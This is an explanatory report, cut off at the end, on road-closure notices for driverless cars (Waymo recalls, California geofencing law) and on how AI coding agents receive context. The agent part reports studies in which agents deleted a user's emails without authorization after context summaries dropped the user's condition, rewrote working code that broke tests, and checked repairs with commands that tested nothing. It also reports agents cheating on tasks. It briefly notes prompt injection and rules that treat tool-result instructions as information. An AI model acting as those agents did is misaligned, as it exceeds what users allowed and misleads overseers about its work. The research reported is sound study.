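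Publishing the plan in advance avoids this delay, but plans change. The marks for a verified start and end let software distinguish a scheduled closure from one that somebody on site has confirmed. A route planner can avoid Route 9 from 10 p.m. in either case. The distinction matters for a car that has to use the road, which should be ready for the lanes to be open or closed until someone confirms the closure.

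Suppose rain stops the work and the crew reopens the lanes at 2 a.m. The supervisor reports this, and the agency changes the end time or removes the closure from the next edition of the feed. The closure disappears if a fleet's software replaces its whole list at every download, but software that only adds new entries will keep sending cars around an open road until 5 a.m. With a TIM, the agency can broadcast a corrected version under the same identifier or stop broadcasting. Either way, a car that has already driven out of range will keep the old message until the 420 minutes run out.

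The builder of a warning system must choose how long each message lasts. Messages that expire after a few minutes unless renewed clear quickly once a road reopens, but if the sender's computer fails, the warning disappears while workers are still in the lane. Longer-lasting messages survive such a failure but leave more false warnings after the road reopens. Since hitting a worker is much worse than taking a detour, a car should treat the lanes as possibly still closed when a warning expires without a message that they have reopened.

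A TIM's duration field only goes up to 32,000 minutes, or about 22 days, and the highest value means the message never expires. To cover the Deer Valley ramp closure, which was to last about eight weeks, an agency would have to either reissue the TIM or send one that never expires and remember to withdraw it.

None of this helps when nobody enters a closure in the feed. A road with no work zones looks the same there as a road whose crews do not report them. To find out how complete the feed is, an operator has to compare it with what its cars encounter, as in the earlier table of closure notices and ramp conditions.

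### Queue-warning trucks in Indiana

Most evidence that these warnings change behavior comes from human drivers. Indiana's road agency placed trucks ahead of interstate work zones as a visual warning of queues, which are hard to mark with a fixed sign because the back of a queue moves. Drivers could also receive digital alerts through Apple Maps, Waze and the built-in displays of Stellantis vehicles.

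*Impacts to Traffic Behaviour From Queue Warning Truck* (Sakhare, Mahlberg and colleagues, 2022) used connected-vehicle data to compare more than 370 hours of queueing with queue warning trucks present to 52 hours without them. Hard braking, a sign of near misses, was 80% lower when the trucks were present and the digital alerts were on.

Published accounts of the study differ on its hours. USDOT's *Indiana DOT's 26 Month Pilot Study...* (2023) gives the time without trucks as 58 hours, not 52. If the researchers compared hard braking per hour and the number of events was the same, using 58 hours would lower the reduction only from 80% to 78%. The accounts differ more on the total hours of alerts in the 26-month program. The abstract by Sakhare and colleagues gives more than 45,000 on Purdue University's site, but 16,000 in the federal transportation library's copy. That total does not affect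 the braking comparison.

A bigger problem is that nobody assigned trucks to queues at random. If the agency sent trucks where it expected queues, the hours without trucks may include more queues that formed suddenly, for instance after a crash. Drivers brake harder for those anyway, which would make the trucks look more effective than they were. If the agency instead sent trucks to the most dangerous sites, the comparison could understate their effect. The program ran from May 2020 to July 2022 and used 53 trucks, but USDOT reports that the braking and speed data cover only May to July 2021.

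The study also cannot separate the effect of the digital alerts from that of the trucks' visual warnings, because drivers had both. Traffic began to slow about 1,500 to 2,000 feet before the truck, or 16 to 21 seconds away at 65 mph. On a straight road, drivers may well have seen the truck from there, so seeing it could account for much of the effect. A better test would compare queues with neither warning, only the truck, only the alert, and both.

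The Indiana study is only indirect evidence about driverless cars. Human drivers read an alert, look for the hazard and slow down to varying degrees. A driverless car responds as its engineers programmed it to, which could mean slowing down every time or never. The study supports sending warnings before vehicles reach a queue, but each fleet operator has to measure how its own software responds.

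### Connected trucks in Wyoming

Wyoming tested V2I messages on 402 miles of Interstate 80, a freight route with severe winds and winter storms. The state's transportation department fitted about 320 heavy trucks, highway patrol vehicles and snowplows with radios. Tablets showed the drivers advisory warnings about weather, work zones and closures, and the drivers decided what to do.

The project team's own results appear in USDOT's *The Wyoming CV Pilot...* (2023):

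| Alert | Drivers who responded | Response counted |
|---|---|---|
| High wind | 60% | Slowed down or stopped |
| Work zone | 56% | Slowed down or exited |
| Winter storm | 50% | Slowed down |

These figures show what drivers did after an alert, but some might have done the same without it, since a truck driver can feel a crosswind and an ordinary sign also announces a work zone. To measure the effect of the alerts, the team would need to know how many drivers without a tablet slowed down at the same place and time. The alert added 11 percentage points if 45% of drivers would have slowed for a work zone anyway, but almost nothing if 55% would have.

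The team also compared a baseline year, December 2016 to November 2017, with a trial period from January 2021 to April 2022. The share of vehicles traveling within 10 mph of the speed limit rose from 58.9% to 66.4%, but traffic, enforcement and weather may all have changed in the more than three years between the two periods. Connected vehicles were below the limit in 44% of observations, compared with 38% for other vehicles. However, the connected vehicles were heavy trucks, snowplows and patrol vehicles, some of which have reason to travel slowly with or without a tablet.

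None of the roughly 320 connected vehicles was in a reported crash from December 2020 through February 2022. With so few vehicles, that result means little without an estimate of how many crashes they would normally have had in those 15 months.

USDOT also commissioned an independent evaluation. It published lessons from the evaluation in *Implement a Quality Check Process with Active Participation by Agency Staff* (2022), which covers how the state made and delivered its messages. The document does not estimate the messages' effect on speeds or crashes, so it cannot confirm that the alerts made drivers slow down. It does report that some messages were wrong, a problem the response rates do not show.

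Starting in October 2019, Wyoming used software to generate TIMs from an application its transportation department already had. The state's 76 roadside units were on average more than five miles apart, so it also placed the messages in a data exchange, from which satellite providers could collect and distribute them. According to USDOT, vehicles might not receive the messages correctly, and a message might not match what the traffic management center had sent. Contractors also needed a better way to report where work zones were and how long they would last.

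A system that generates messages automatically can repeat one mistake in every vehicle on the road. USDOT recommends that agency staff check the messages and that users have a standard way to report errors, because an active and well-informed reporting team had proved essential for finding them. A builder can trace an error by saving each warning as the crew entered it, as the center sent it, and as a test vehicle received it. If the entry is wrong, the crew needs a better form or map. If the entry is right but the sent message is wrong, the fault is in the message-generating software. If only the received copy is wrong, the radio link and the receiver need checking.

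A message can also arrive exactly as sent but be out of date. During the trial, the average time before Wyoming refreshed a road-condition report fell from 3.9 hours to 3.2, but ice can form or melt much faster than that. A message about road conditions should therefore include both the time somebody last observed the road and the time the computer sent the message.

The pilot's evaluation also showed that a warning system needs a second communication technology to keep data flowing when equipment or applications fail. Driverless fleets that depend on one cellular network have no such backup, and a storm that closes a road may also cut their connection.

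### California's emergency geofencing messages

A road agency can publish details of a work zone days ahead, but a fire department arriving at a burning building needs to keep driverless cars away at once. California provided a way to do this in section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets officials send an "emergency geofencing message" ordering driverless cars to leave or avoid an emergency area.

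This is an unrequested command. The official sends it to the company that operates the cars, which must pass it on to them. The law covers only vehicles with no human operator on board.

Officials who may send these messages include emergency dispatchers, police officers and other first responders. They may use any commonly available means of communication and identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable and customary method. The message must also include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official may extend it.

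A dispatcher could write, "Building fire at Fifth and Main. Keep vehicles out of the surrounding two blocks for 90 minutes." The dispatcher does not need special software or coordinates, which helps in the first minutes of an emergency. The company operating the vehicles must then turn the words into a boundary on its map. An intersection is only a point, so if the message left out the surrounding blocks, someone would have to guess whether the cars should avoid one corner or half a mile of road.

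The company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the cars do not have to be gone by then. A car going 30 mph travels a mile in two minutes, so some cars may enter the area before they receive the instruction, and those already inside may be stuck in traffic. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced regulations under which cars inside the area must exit and no more may enter. If the company violates them, the department can restrict or suspend the driverless-car permit it issued to the company.

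The company must also keep a telephone line for emergency officials. A remote human operator with an overview of the fleet must answer calls within 30 seconds whenever the company's cars are on public roads. Each car needs a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, although heavy commercial vehicles are exempt from this requirement. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

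The two time limits therefore apply to different problems:

| | Geofencing message | Call to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical use** | Keep all of a company's cars away from a fire | Move one car that is blocking a fire engine |
| **Deadline** | Direct the fleet within two minutes | Have a human answer within 30 seconds |
| **What the deadline leaves open** | When the last car leaves | When the car moves |

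An official should set up the channel before an emergency, because a company has up to 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the necessary information after it gets notice that the official wants to send geofencing messages. Setting up access early also lets the two agree on how the company will recognize a genuine sender.

A company still needs a feed of planned work zones, because the law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which excludes a ramp closure that an agency announced the week before. The law also provides for extending a zone but not for ending one early. If firefighters leave after 20 minutes of a 90-minute closure, the company needs a way to learn that its vehicles may use the streets again.

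To judge how well the channel works, a city would need to know when the official sent each message, when the company received it, when the company directed its fleet, and when the last car left. The section does not require anyone to publish these times. The DMV's announcement lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking among the new data that companies must report, but not response times to geofencing messages. A city that starts sending these messages should therefore keep its own log.

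Officers at the scene can also direct a car by hand, but the car may stop following a signal when it loses sight of the officer. One of two recalls that Waymo announced in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November. Like a closure notice, a hand signal needs a rule for when it ends. A signal to stop should remain in force until the officer gives another one, even if a passing truck hides the officer for a few seconds.

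### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The other November recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The problem began in Phoenix on 11 April, when a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and the five entries described earlier followed on 19 April. The company's safety committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures", Waymo told NHTSA.

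On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. In the same filing, Waymo attributed this to software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles and reported the recall to the regulator on 12 June, the date given in the acknowledgment letter from NHTSA (2026). Since Waymo owned all the vehicles, it could send out the new software itself, which it did between 16 and 29 June. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

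The remedy combined new software with operational changes. The software was meant to recognize freeway construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The operational changes were meant to identify planned construction zones, reduce the chance of entering them, and give remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. These changes are more relevant to closure notices, but the filing does not include details of how they work.

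The problem returned in the fall. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) draws on the second recall report, which lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

Sources disagree on the date of those three entries, which affects how one judges the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 9 November, based on the recall documents. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) says three cars entered on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, which would put the entries before the update. The later date is more likely. KQED's 17 November report, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, also places the Burlingame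 entries in the previous week, after the update, so the update evidently had not solved the problem.

According to Rivers, a day after the Burlingame entries, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

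On 19 November, Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles. The company was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month and kept its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

It would be easy to read this history as a case for better closure notices, and in part it is. But the cars also had evidence in front of them:

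| Events | What an advance notice could have done | What the cars could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix, 11 and 19 April:** six cars | Kept the cars away from closed ramps, since the work was planned | Ramp closure signs, which the cars did not recognize |
| **Bay Area, 18 May:** seven cars | Warned of closed lanes, if an agency had published them correctly | Cones, which the cars drove between |
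| **Various sites, 1 October to 6 November:** eight events | Unclear without the closure times and details for each site | Evidence that a lane was closed, though the published accounts do not describe each site |
| **Bay Area, 9 November:** three cars | Warned of the construction closure, if an agency had published it correctly | Cones marking the closed lanes |

The Phoenix entries offer the best case for a notice. A car notified in advance that a ramp would be shut when it arrived could have planned another route, even if it would have failed to read the sign. Recognizing the sign would also have been enough to keep a car out, so a car entered only because it had no notice and did not recognize the sign.

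The May events are stronger evidence of poor recognition and priorities. A lane-level notice might have kept the cars away from the site, but it would not have corrected software that drove between cones to avoid another hazard. Wilkins quotes an official description, from the November recall, of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This also points to a fault in the cars' own perception and decisions.

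Waymo's report on the first recall does not disclose which closure data the Phoenix cars had. The cars may have received no notice, which would call for a new source of data. They may have received a notice with the wrong ramp or the wrong hour, which would call for better checks on an existing source. Or they may have received a correct notice that the route planner did not use, which would call for a change in how the software uses what it receives. Waymo's promise of better awareness of closures and a better response to them is consistent with all three explanations.

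When one car enters a closed ramp or lane, the operator can warn the rest of the fleet without waiting for the road agency. On the day with multiple entries, this would have helped only if there was enough time between them, and Waymo's report does not include the intervals. Even so, a fleet operator should treat the first entry as a report of a likely closure and send other cars around it while a person checks.

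Potter reports that before Waymo can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that the company's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Better closure data alone would probably not meet that condition, and it should not, because a crew can put out cones before anyone updates the feed. A car must be able to stay out of the closed lane until the update arrives.

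To find out which layer failed in a future incident, the operator would need the closure notice with its time of receipt, the planned route before and after the notice arrived, and the camera data from the approach. If the car received the notice but the route did not change, engineers should check the planner. If the agency published a notice but the car never received it, the fault is in delivery. If the agency published nothing, someone has to ask the crew when it set out the cones and whom it told.

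## Giving software agents context before and during a task

A driverless car can receive a road closure notice with separate fields for place, time and direction, while a tool-using agent gets the same fact as text, mixed in with everything else it has been told. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests. On each call, the model has only its training and the text the application sends it. The context window is the limit on the length of that text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For recent models, it is often about a million tokens.

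The text that the application sends to the model grows as the agent works. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a loop in which the model requests an action, such as opening a file, and the application adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A fact that an engineer mentioned in the morning can therefore affect an action in the afternoon only if the application still includes it in the text.

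### Six routes into the context

| Route | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's standing instructions** | The company or team that built the application | On every call to the model | The product changes and nobody edits the instructions |
| **User's request** | The person who sets the task | From the start of the task | Circumstances change while the agent works |
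| **Project instruction file** | Anyone who can change the project's files, sometimes including agents | At the start of each session | Someone changes the code but not the file |
| **Stored memory** | The user or the agent, depending on the product | At the start of a session, or when the agent searches it | A temporary fact stays after the situation has ended |
| **Tool results** | Whoever controls the file, web page or database that the tool reads | After the tool runs | The source changes after the agent has read it |
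| **Messages during the task** | The user, and anyone else the application allows | On the next call to the model | The situation changes again, or a later summary omits the message |

The developer's standing instructions, often called the system prompt, suit facts that hold for every user. An engineer at a customer's company usually cannot edit them, so facts about that company's servers have to go elsewhere. The user's request suits facts that are known at the start and matter only for that task.

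A project instruction file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that developers keep with their code to tell coding agents how to build, test and change it. Because it is stored with the code, its history normally shows who wrote each line and when. An agent's stored memory carries facts from one session to the next, but an entry such as "the billing database is frozen" is dangerous without a date because the agent can't tell whether it is still true.

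Tool results can be the most current source, but only at the moment the tool runs. If the agent checks a database at 14:00 and finds no jobs running, that result is still in its context at 16:00 and looks just as valid. The agent also gets only the facts it looks for, so a tool does not supply information the agent does not know it is missing.

### Authority to instruct and reliability as evidence

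When instructions from two routes conflict, the model needs to know which one prevails. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and was revised on 29 October 2026. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the revised version, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits. A new part covers how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in practice.

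Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions count. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, although it is not a strict ranking. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives tool output no authority of its own. Both rules help protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

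The authority of an instruction file depends on where the application puts it. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI insert the file into a user message before the task, so a line that a colleague wrote last year can have about the same authority as the user's own request.

A source's authority to instruct an agent is different from its reliability as a source of fact. A developer's instructions from June may state that payroll runs on Mondays. They outrank a status check the agent makes on a Friday afternoon, but the check is much better evidence of whether payroll is running then. An agent that ranks its sources only by authority will wrongly rely on the instructions to answer that question.

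Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code followed one convention and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the code might write status messages to a log while the file required them to be printed. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project twice. Their new code followed the file in 90.1% of choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

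Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it changed working code to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 of them.

The researchers repeated the experiment after adding one more sentence to the user's own instruction file. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. Because the added sentence was also an instruction, it allowed the agents to use the better evidence.

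The extra sentence can also mislead an agent, which the experiment could not show because the file was always the outdated source. A team that has just decided to switch from printing to logging may write the new rule first and convert the old code later. An agent given the extra sentence would then keep printing. It is safer to word rules and descriptions differently, so that the agent can tell what to obey and what to check. A rule might read "Use logging in all new code, even where old code prints", and a description might read "As of March 2026, the code uses logging".

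### Whether instruction files help coding agents

Developers have added instruction files to more than 60,000 public code repositories. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help, using four pairings of a coding agent and a model. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of faults in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked without a file, with a model-written file, or, on the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

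Machine-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while human-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between human-written and machine-written files was. The paper gives that difference as 7%, though the averages imply 4.4%.

Both kinds of file made the work more expensive. On the new tasks, the average cost per task was:

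| Model | No file | Machine-written file | Human-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The increase averaged 23% for machine-written files and 19% for human-written ones across the four models, but GPT-5.2 accounts for much of it. The agents followed the files. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which costs money whether or not it improves the result. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. An overview mostly repeats what an agent can easily learn by listing the folders.

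*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in running time and output instead. The researchers ran Codex on 124 past code changes from 10 repositories, with and without each repository's own file. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, or 29%, and the median output fell by 17%. The changes were at most 100 lines long, and the researchers had selected the repositories for their informative files. They inspected 50 outputs for obvious failures but did not otherwise test whether the code was correct, so a file may well save time on small jobs without making success more likely.

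*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) later compared three conditions on 17 tasks from three repositories: no file, the whole human-written file in every session, and reference pages that the agent could open on demand. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no file and 56% in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 59% with no file, 57% with the whole file and 53% with the reference pages. With so few tasks, the study would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit. Khatri also examined runs that narrowly failed and found design mistakes and bugs rather than missing facts that a file could have supplied.

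One warning did seem to change how Claude Code worked. In one repository, the instruction file said the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task without the file, 2.4 times with it, and 1.7 times with the reference pages. Its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. These figures come from at most five tasks, in an analysis Khatri had not planned in advance, and Codex showed no such reduction. Still, this kind of fact should be in an instruction file, because an agent cannot know how long the tests take before running them.

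These results are evidence against asking a model to summarize a project and committing whatever it writes, but better files could still help. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers refined their files by testing them on artificial bugs, and that agents then solved more tasks. A builder can run the same tasks with and without a proposed line, and keep the line only if it prevents a mistake or saves work.

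### The cost of an outdated line

A useful instruction can become harmful when the code changes. Xu and Wu cite figures showing that in 441 company repositories, developers had committed 73.8% of AI configuration files once and never modified them. An automatic checker flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 public repositories. Even active projects fall behind. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React software library, but a file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

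Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real outdated lines by giving agents the same bugs to fix with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted. They analyzed 732 runs with two models. One line gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved, and agents ran that command in 78 of 80 runs. They often passed its output through a second program that reported success, although no tests had run. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing.

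Agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a success rate would not have revealed the problem. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. Deleting the line did not reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests itself. No agent repaired the file in any run, so the next session would have had the same trouble. To catch such a line, a maintainer can run every command in the file automatically whenever the code changes and treat "no tests found" as a failure.

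### What summaries leave out

During a long task, the session's text can approach the context window's limit. The application then usually has a model summarize the session and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model unless the agent finds it again.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to suggest emails for deletion. The user had told it not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. It then received a user message that prompted it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's condition.

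Across a larger set of tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries and other ways of shortening the text kept only 17% of the users' constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. In 44 real coding sessions, users had given 269 constraints, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Much of the difference probably comes from the material. Wang and colleagues mostly inserted a single constraint into about 100,000 tokens of other text, and they tested mainly smaller models. In real coding sessions, many constraints describe the product itself, so the agent keeps encountering them as it works.

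The 81% average hides a difference that matters for warnings. Summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can see a half-finished feature in the code, but nothing in the code shows that the user said not to touch a certain database.

Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In another test by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules did not cause them to start.

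Summarizing earlier and more often had little effect on task scores for the two models with the largest context windows. A builder who looks only at scores will miss the problem, as with the outdated test command.

The remedy is to keep constraints out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a separate list, and attach the list after compaction. The list kept more than 90% of constraints. On questions with one permitted and one forbidden answer, the share of permitted answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The basic method only adds to the list, so a builder also needs a way to remove expired constraints.

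As a simpler safeguard, *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word beside each new summary. This preserves a fact in the first request but not a warning the user sends later.

### Messages sent while the agent is working

Anthropic's usage study found that people most often interrupt Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some applications hold such a message until the agent has finished its turn, while others pass it on sooner. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for instance, links to a developer guide on "mid-turn steering". Even then, the model cannot read the message until the application calls the model again. If a tool is already running a long database command, the message will not stop that command unless the application can also cancel it.

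There is little evidence on how well agents use late corrections. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) calls existing research "remarkably sparse" and introduces InterruptBench, a set of web tasks in which the user intervenes partway through. The tasks include actions with lasting effects, which make late corrections difficult. An agent that learns the delivery address is wrong before it places an order only has to change a field, but one that learns afterwards has to cancel or amend the order.

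In the email experiment, when Wang and colleagues repeated the user's condition in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. The reminder helped, but agents still sometimes violated a condition they had just read.

The researchers based that experiment on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described telling an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watching it delete emails from an inbox. Yue had to run to the computer it was working on. An application that can act remotely should also have a remote stop button that works without the model having to read a message.

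### A database change during payroll

Suppose that at 14:10 on Friday 4 December 2026, an agent in London is about to split a column in the staff table of a database called hr-prod. The change would lock the table for several minutes. Payroll is running on the database until 18:00, but the agent finds no active connections when it checks because payroll connects only every 15 minutes. Dana, a payroll engineer, knows about the run and could write, "Careful with the database, payroll is on it."

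The agent could reasonably respond to this by stopping all work, by making a backup and going ahead, or by waiting indefinitely. A better note has four parts:

| Part | Precise note | What the vague note leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | Payroll is reading and updating staff records in hr-prod. | Whether payroll is running now or just uses the database |
| **Scope** | Do not change tables in hr-prod or restart it. You may read from it and change hr-test. | Which database, and what "careful" rules out |
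| **Expiry** | This holds until 18:00 London time on 4 December 2026. Then check that the payroll job is complete before you start. | When the agent may continue |
| **Source** | Dana, payroll engineer, checked the job at 14:05. | Whom to ask, and how old the information is |

The final check is necessary because payroll may overrun. The agent also needs a tool that gives the current time, since a model cannot otherwise detect that 18:00 has passed.

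If the agent is seconds from making the change, Dana should immediately press the application's stop button or send the vague note, and write the precise note afterwards. The vague note should not go anywhere permanent, such as AGENTS.md or stored memory, where it would still discourage agents from using the database months later.

The precise note belongs in the user's request if the task has not started, and in a message to the agent if it has. The application should also keep the note word for word in a list outside the summary, because summaries dropped instructions about what to leave alone 37% of the time in real sessions. It should remove the note once the agent has confirmed that payroll is complete. The note should not go in AGENTS.md, because every session on Monday would load Friday's warning. That file should hold the lasting rule: "Before changing a table in hr-prod, check that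 no payroll job is in progress."

How the note reaches the agent also affects whether the agent must obey it. If Dana is the user, the agent should obey it. If Dana posts it in a team chat that the agent reads with a tool, it arrives as a tool result, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules treat as information, not a command. A sensible agent would still wait, because the fact in the note is reason enough. The developer or user can make such notes binding by instructing the agent in advance to obey any hold that the payroll team places on hr-prod.

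Because an agent can ignore even a recent instruction, a database administrator should also withdraw the agent's permission to change tables in hr-prod until payroll is complete. Before relying on the note alone in less serious cases, a builder can rehearse this one on a copy of the database by sending the note, forcing two or three summaries, telling the agent at 17:50 to continue, and checking whether it waits.

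## Weighing a human report against the system's own sensors

In the payroll example, the agent's check found no connections to the database, but Dana reported that payroll was running. An engineer can design the agent to treat such a report as evidence, like a reading from an instrument with known faults. Under a fixed rule, such as always believing the person, the agent would follow a mistaken colleague as readily as a well-informed one. Here, payroll connects only now and then, so the agent's check is weak evidence against Dana's report, and Dana had looked at the job itself.

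### From a report to a probability

Suppose a car is heading for a road that is blocked on 5% of trips. A reporter with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% sends word that the road is blocked. The car's camera then reads "clear", which it does 30% of the time when the road is blocked and 99% of the time when it is open. Over 10,000 such trips, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Road blocked | Road open | Chance that the road is blocked |
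|---|---|---|---|
| **All trips** | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| **Trips with a report of a blockage** | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| **Trips with a report and a "clear" camera reading** | 135 | 188 | 42% |

Each row keeps only the trips that match the new evidence. The general rule follows from the same step. The chance that a road is blocked and someone reports it is $P(B)\,P(r\mid B)$, and the chance that it is open and someone reports a blockage is $P(O)\,P(r\mid O)$. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes's rule in the form of odds:

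$$\frac{P(B\mid r)}{P(O\mid r)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(O)}\times\frac{P(r\mid B)}{P(r\mid O)}$$

- $B$ and $O$ stand for a blocked and an open road, and $r$ for the report.
- $P(B)/P(O)$ is the odds before the report, here 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
- $P(r\mid B)/P(r\mid O)$ is the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.02 = 45.

The report raises the odds from 1/19 to 45/19, or about 2.37, a 70% chance. The camera reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.99, or about 0.30, and lowers the odds to 0.72, a 42% chance. Applying the camera reading first gives the same result.

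A person's report of a blockage is stronger evidence than the camera's "clear" reading, even though the camera is right on 99% of open roads and the person misses one blockage in ten. The camera also reads "clear" on 30% of blocked roads, perhaps because the cones start around a bend, so that reading divides the odds of a blockage by only 3.3, while the report multiplies them by 45. The chance of a blockage after the report is most sensitive to small changes in the reporter's false-alarm rate. It would still be 68% if the hit rate fell from 90% to 80%, but 32% if the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 10%.

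If entering a closed road is 50 times as bad as taking a detour, the car should detour whenever the chance of a blockage is above 1/50, or 2%. At 42%, it should clearly detour despite what its camera shows. Without the report, the same camera reading would have lowered the chance from 5% to 1.6%, and the car should have driven on.

Four "clear" readings in a row would lower the 70% to just under 2% if the camera's errors were independent, but four frames taken at the same bend amount to little more than one reading.

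The absence of a report can also be evidence. If this reporter was watching the road and sent nothing, the chance of a blockage falls from 5% to 0.5%. If the reporter was off duty, the chance stays at 5%, which is above the threshold for a detour. The channel should therefore send the car information about when a source is watching, as well as what it reports.

### A report copied from another report

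A second driver now reports the same blockage. If this driver has the same hit and false-alarm rates and looked at the road independently, the odds rise by another factor of 45 and the chance of a blockage goes from 70% to 99%. If the driver only repeated the first report, the message would have arrived whether or not the road was blocked, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 70%.

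Often the car can't tell which of these happened. Let $c$ be the chance that the second driver is repeating the first. The likelihood ratio of the second report is then

$$\frac{c+0.90(1-c)}{c+0.02(1-c)}$$

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the road is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 99% |
| 10% | 7.7 | 95% |
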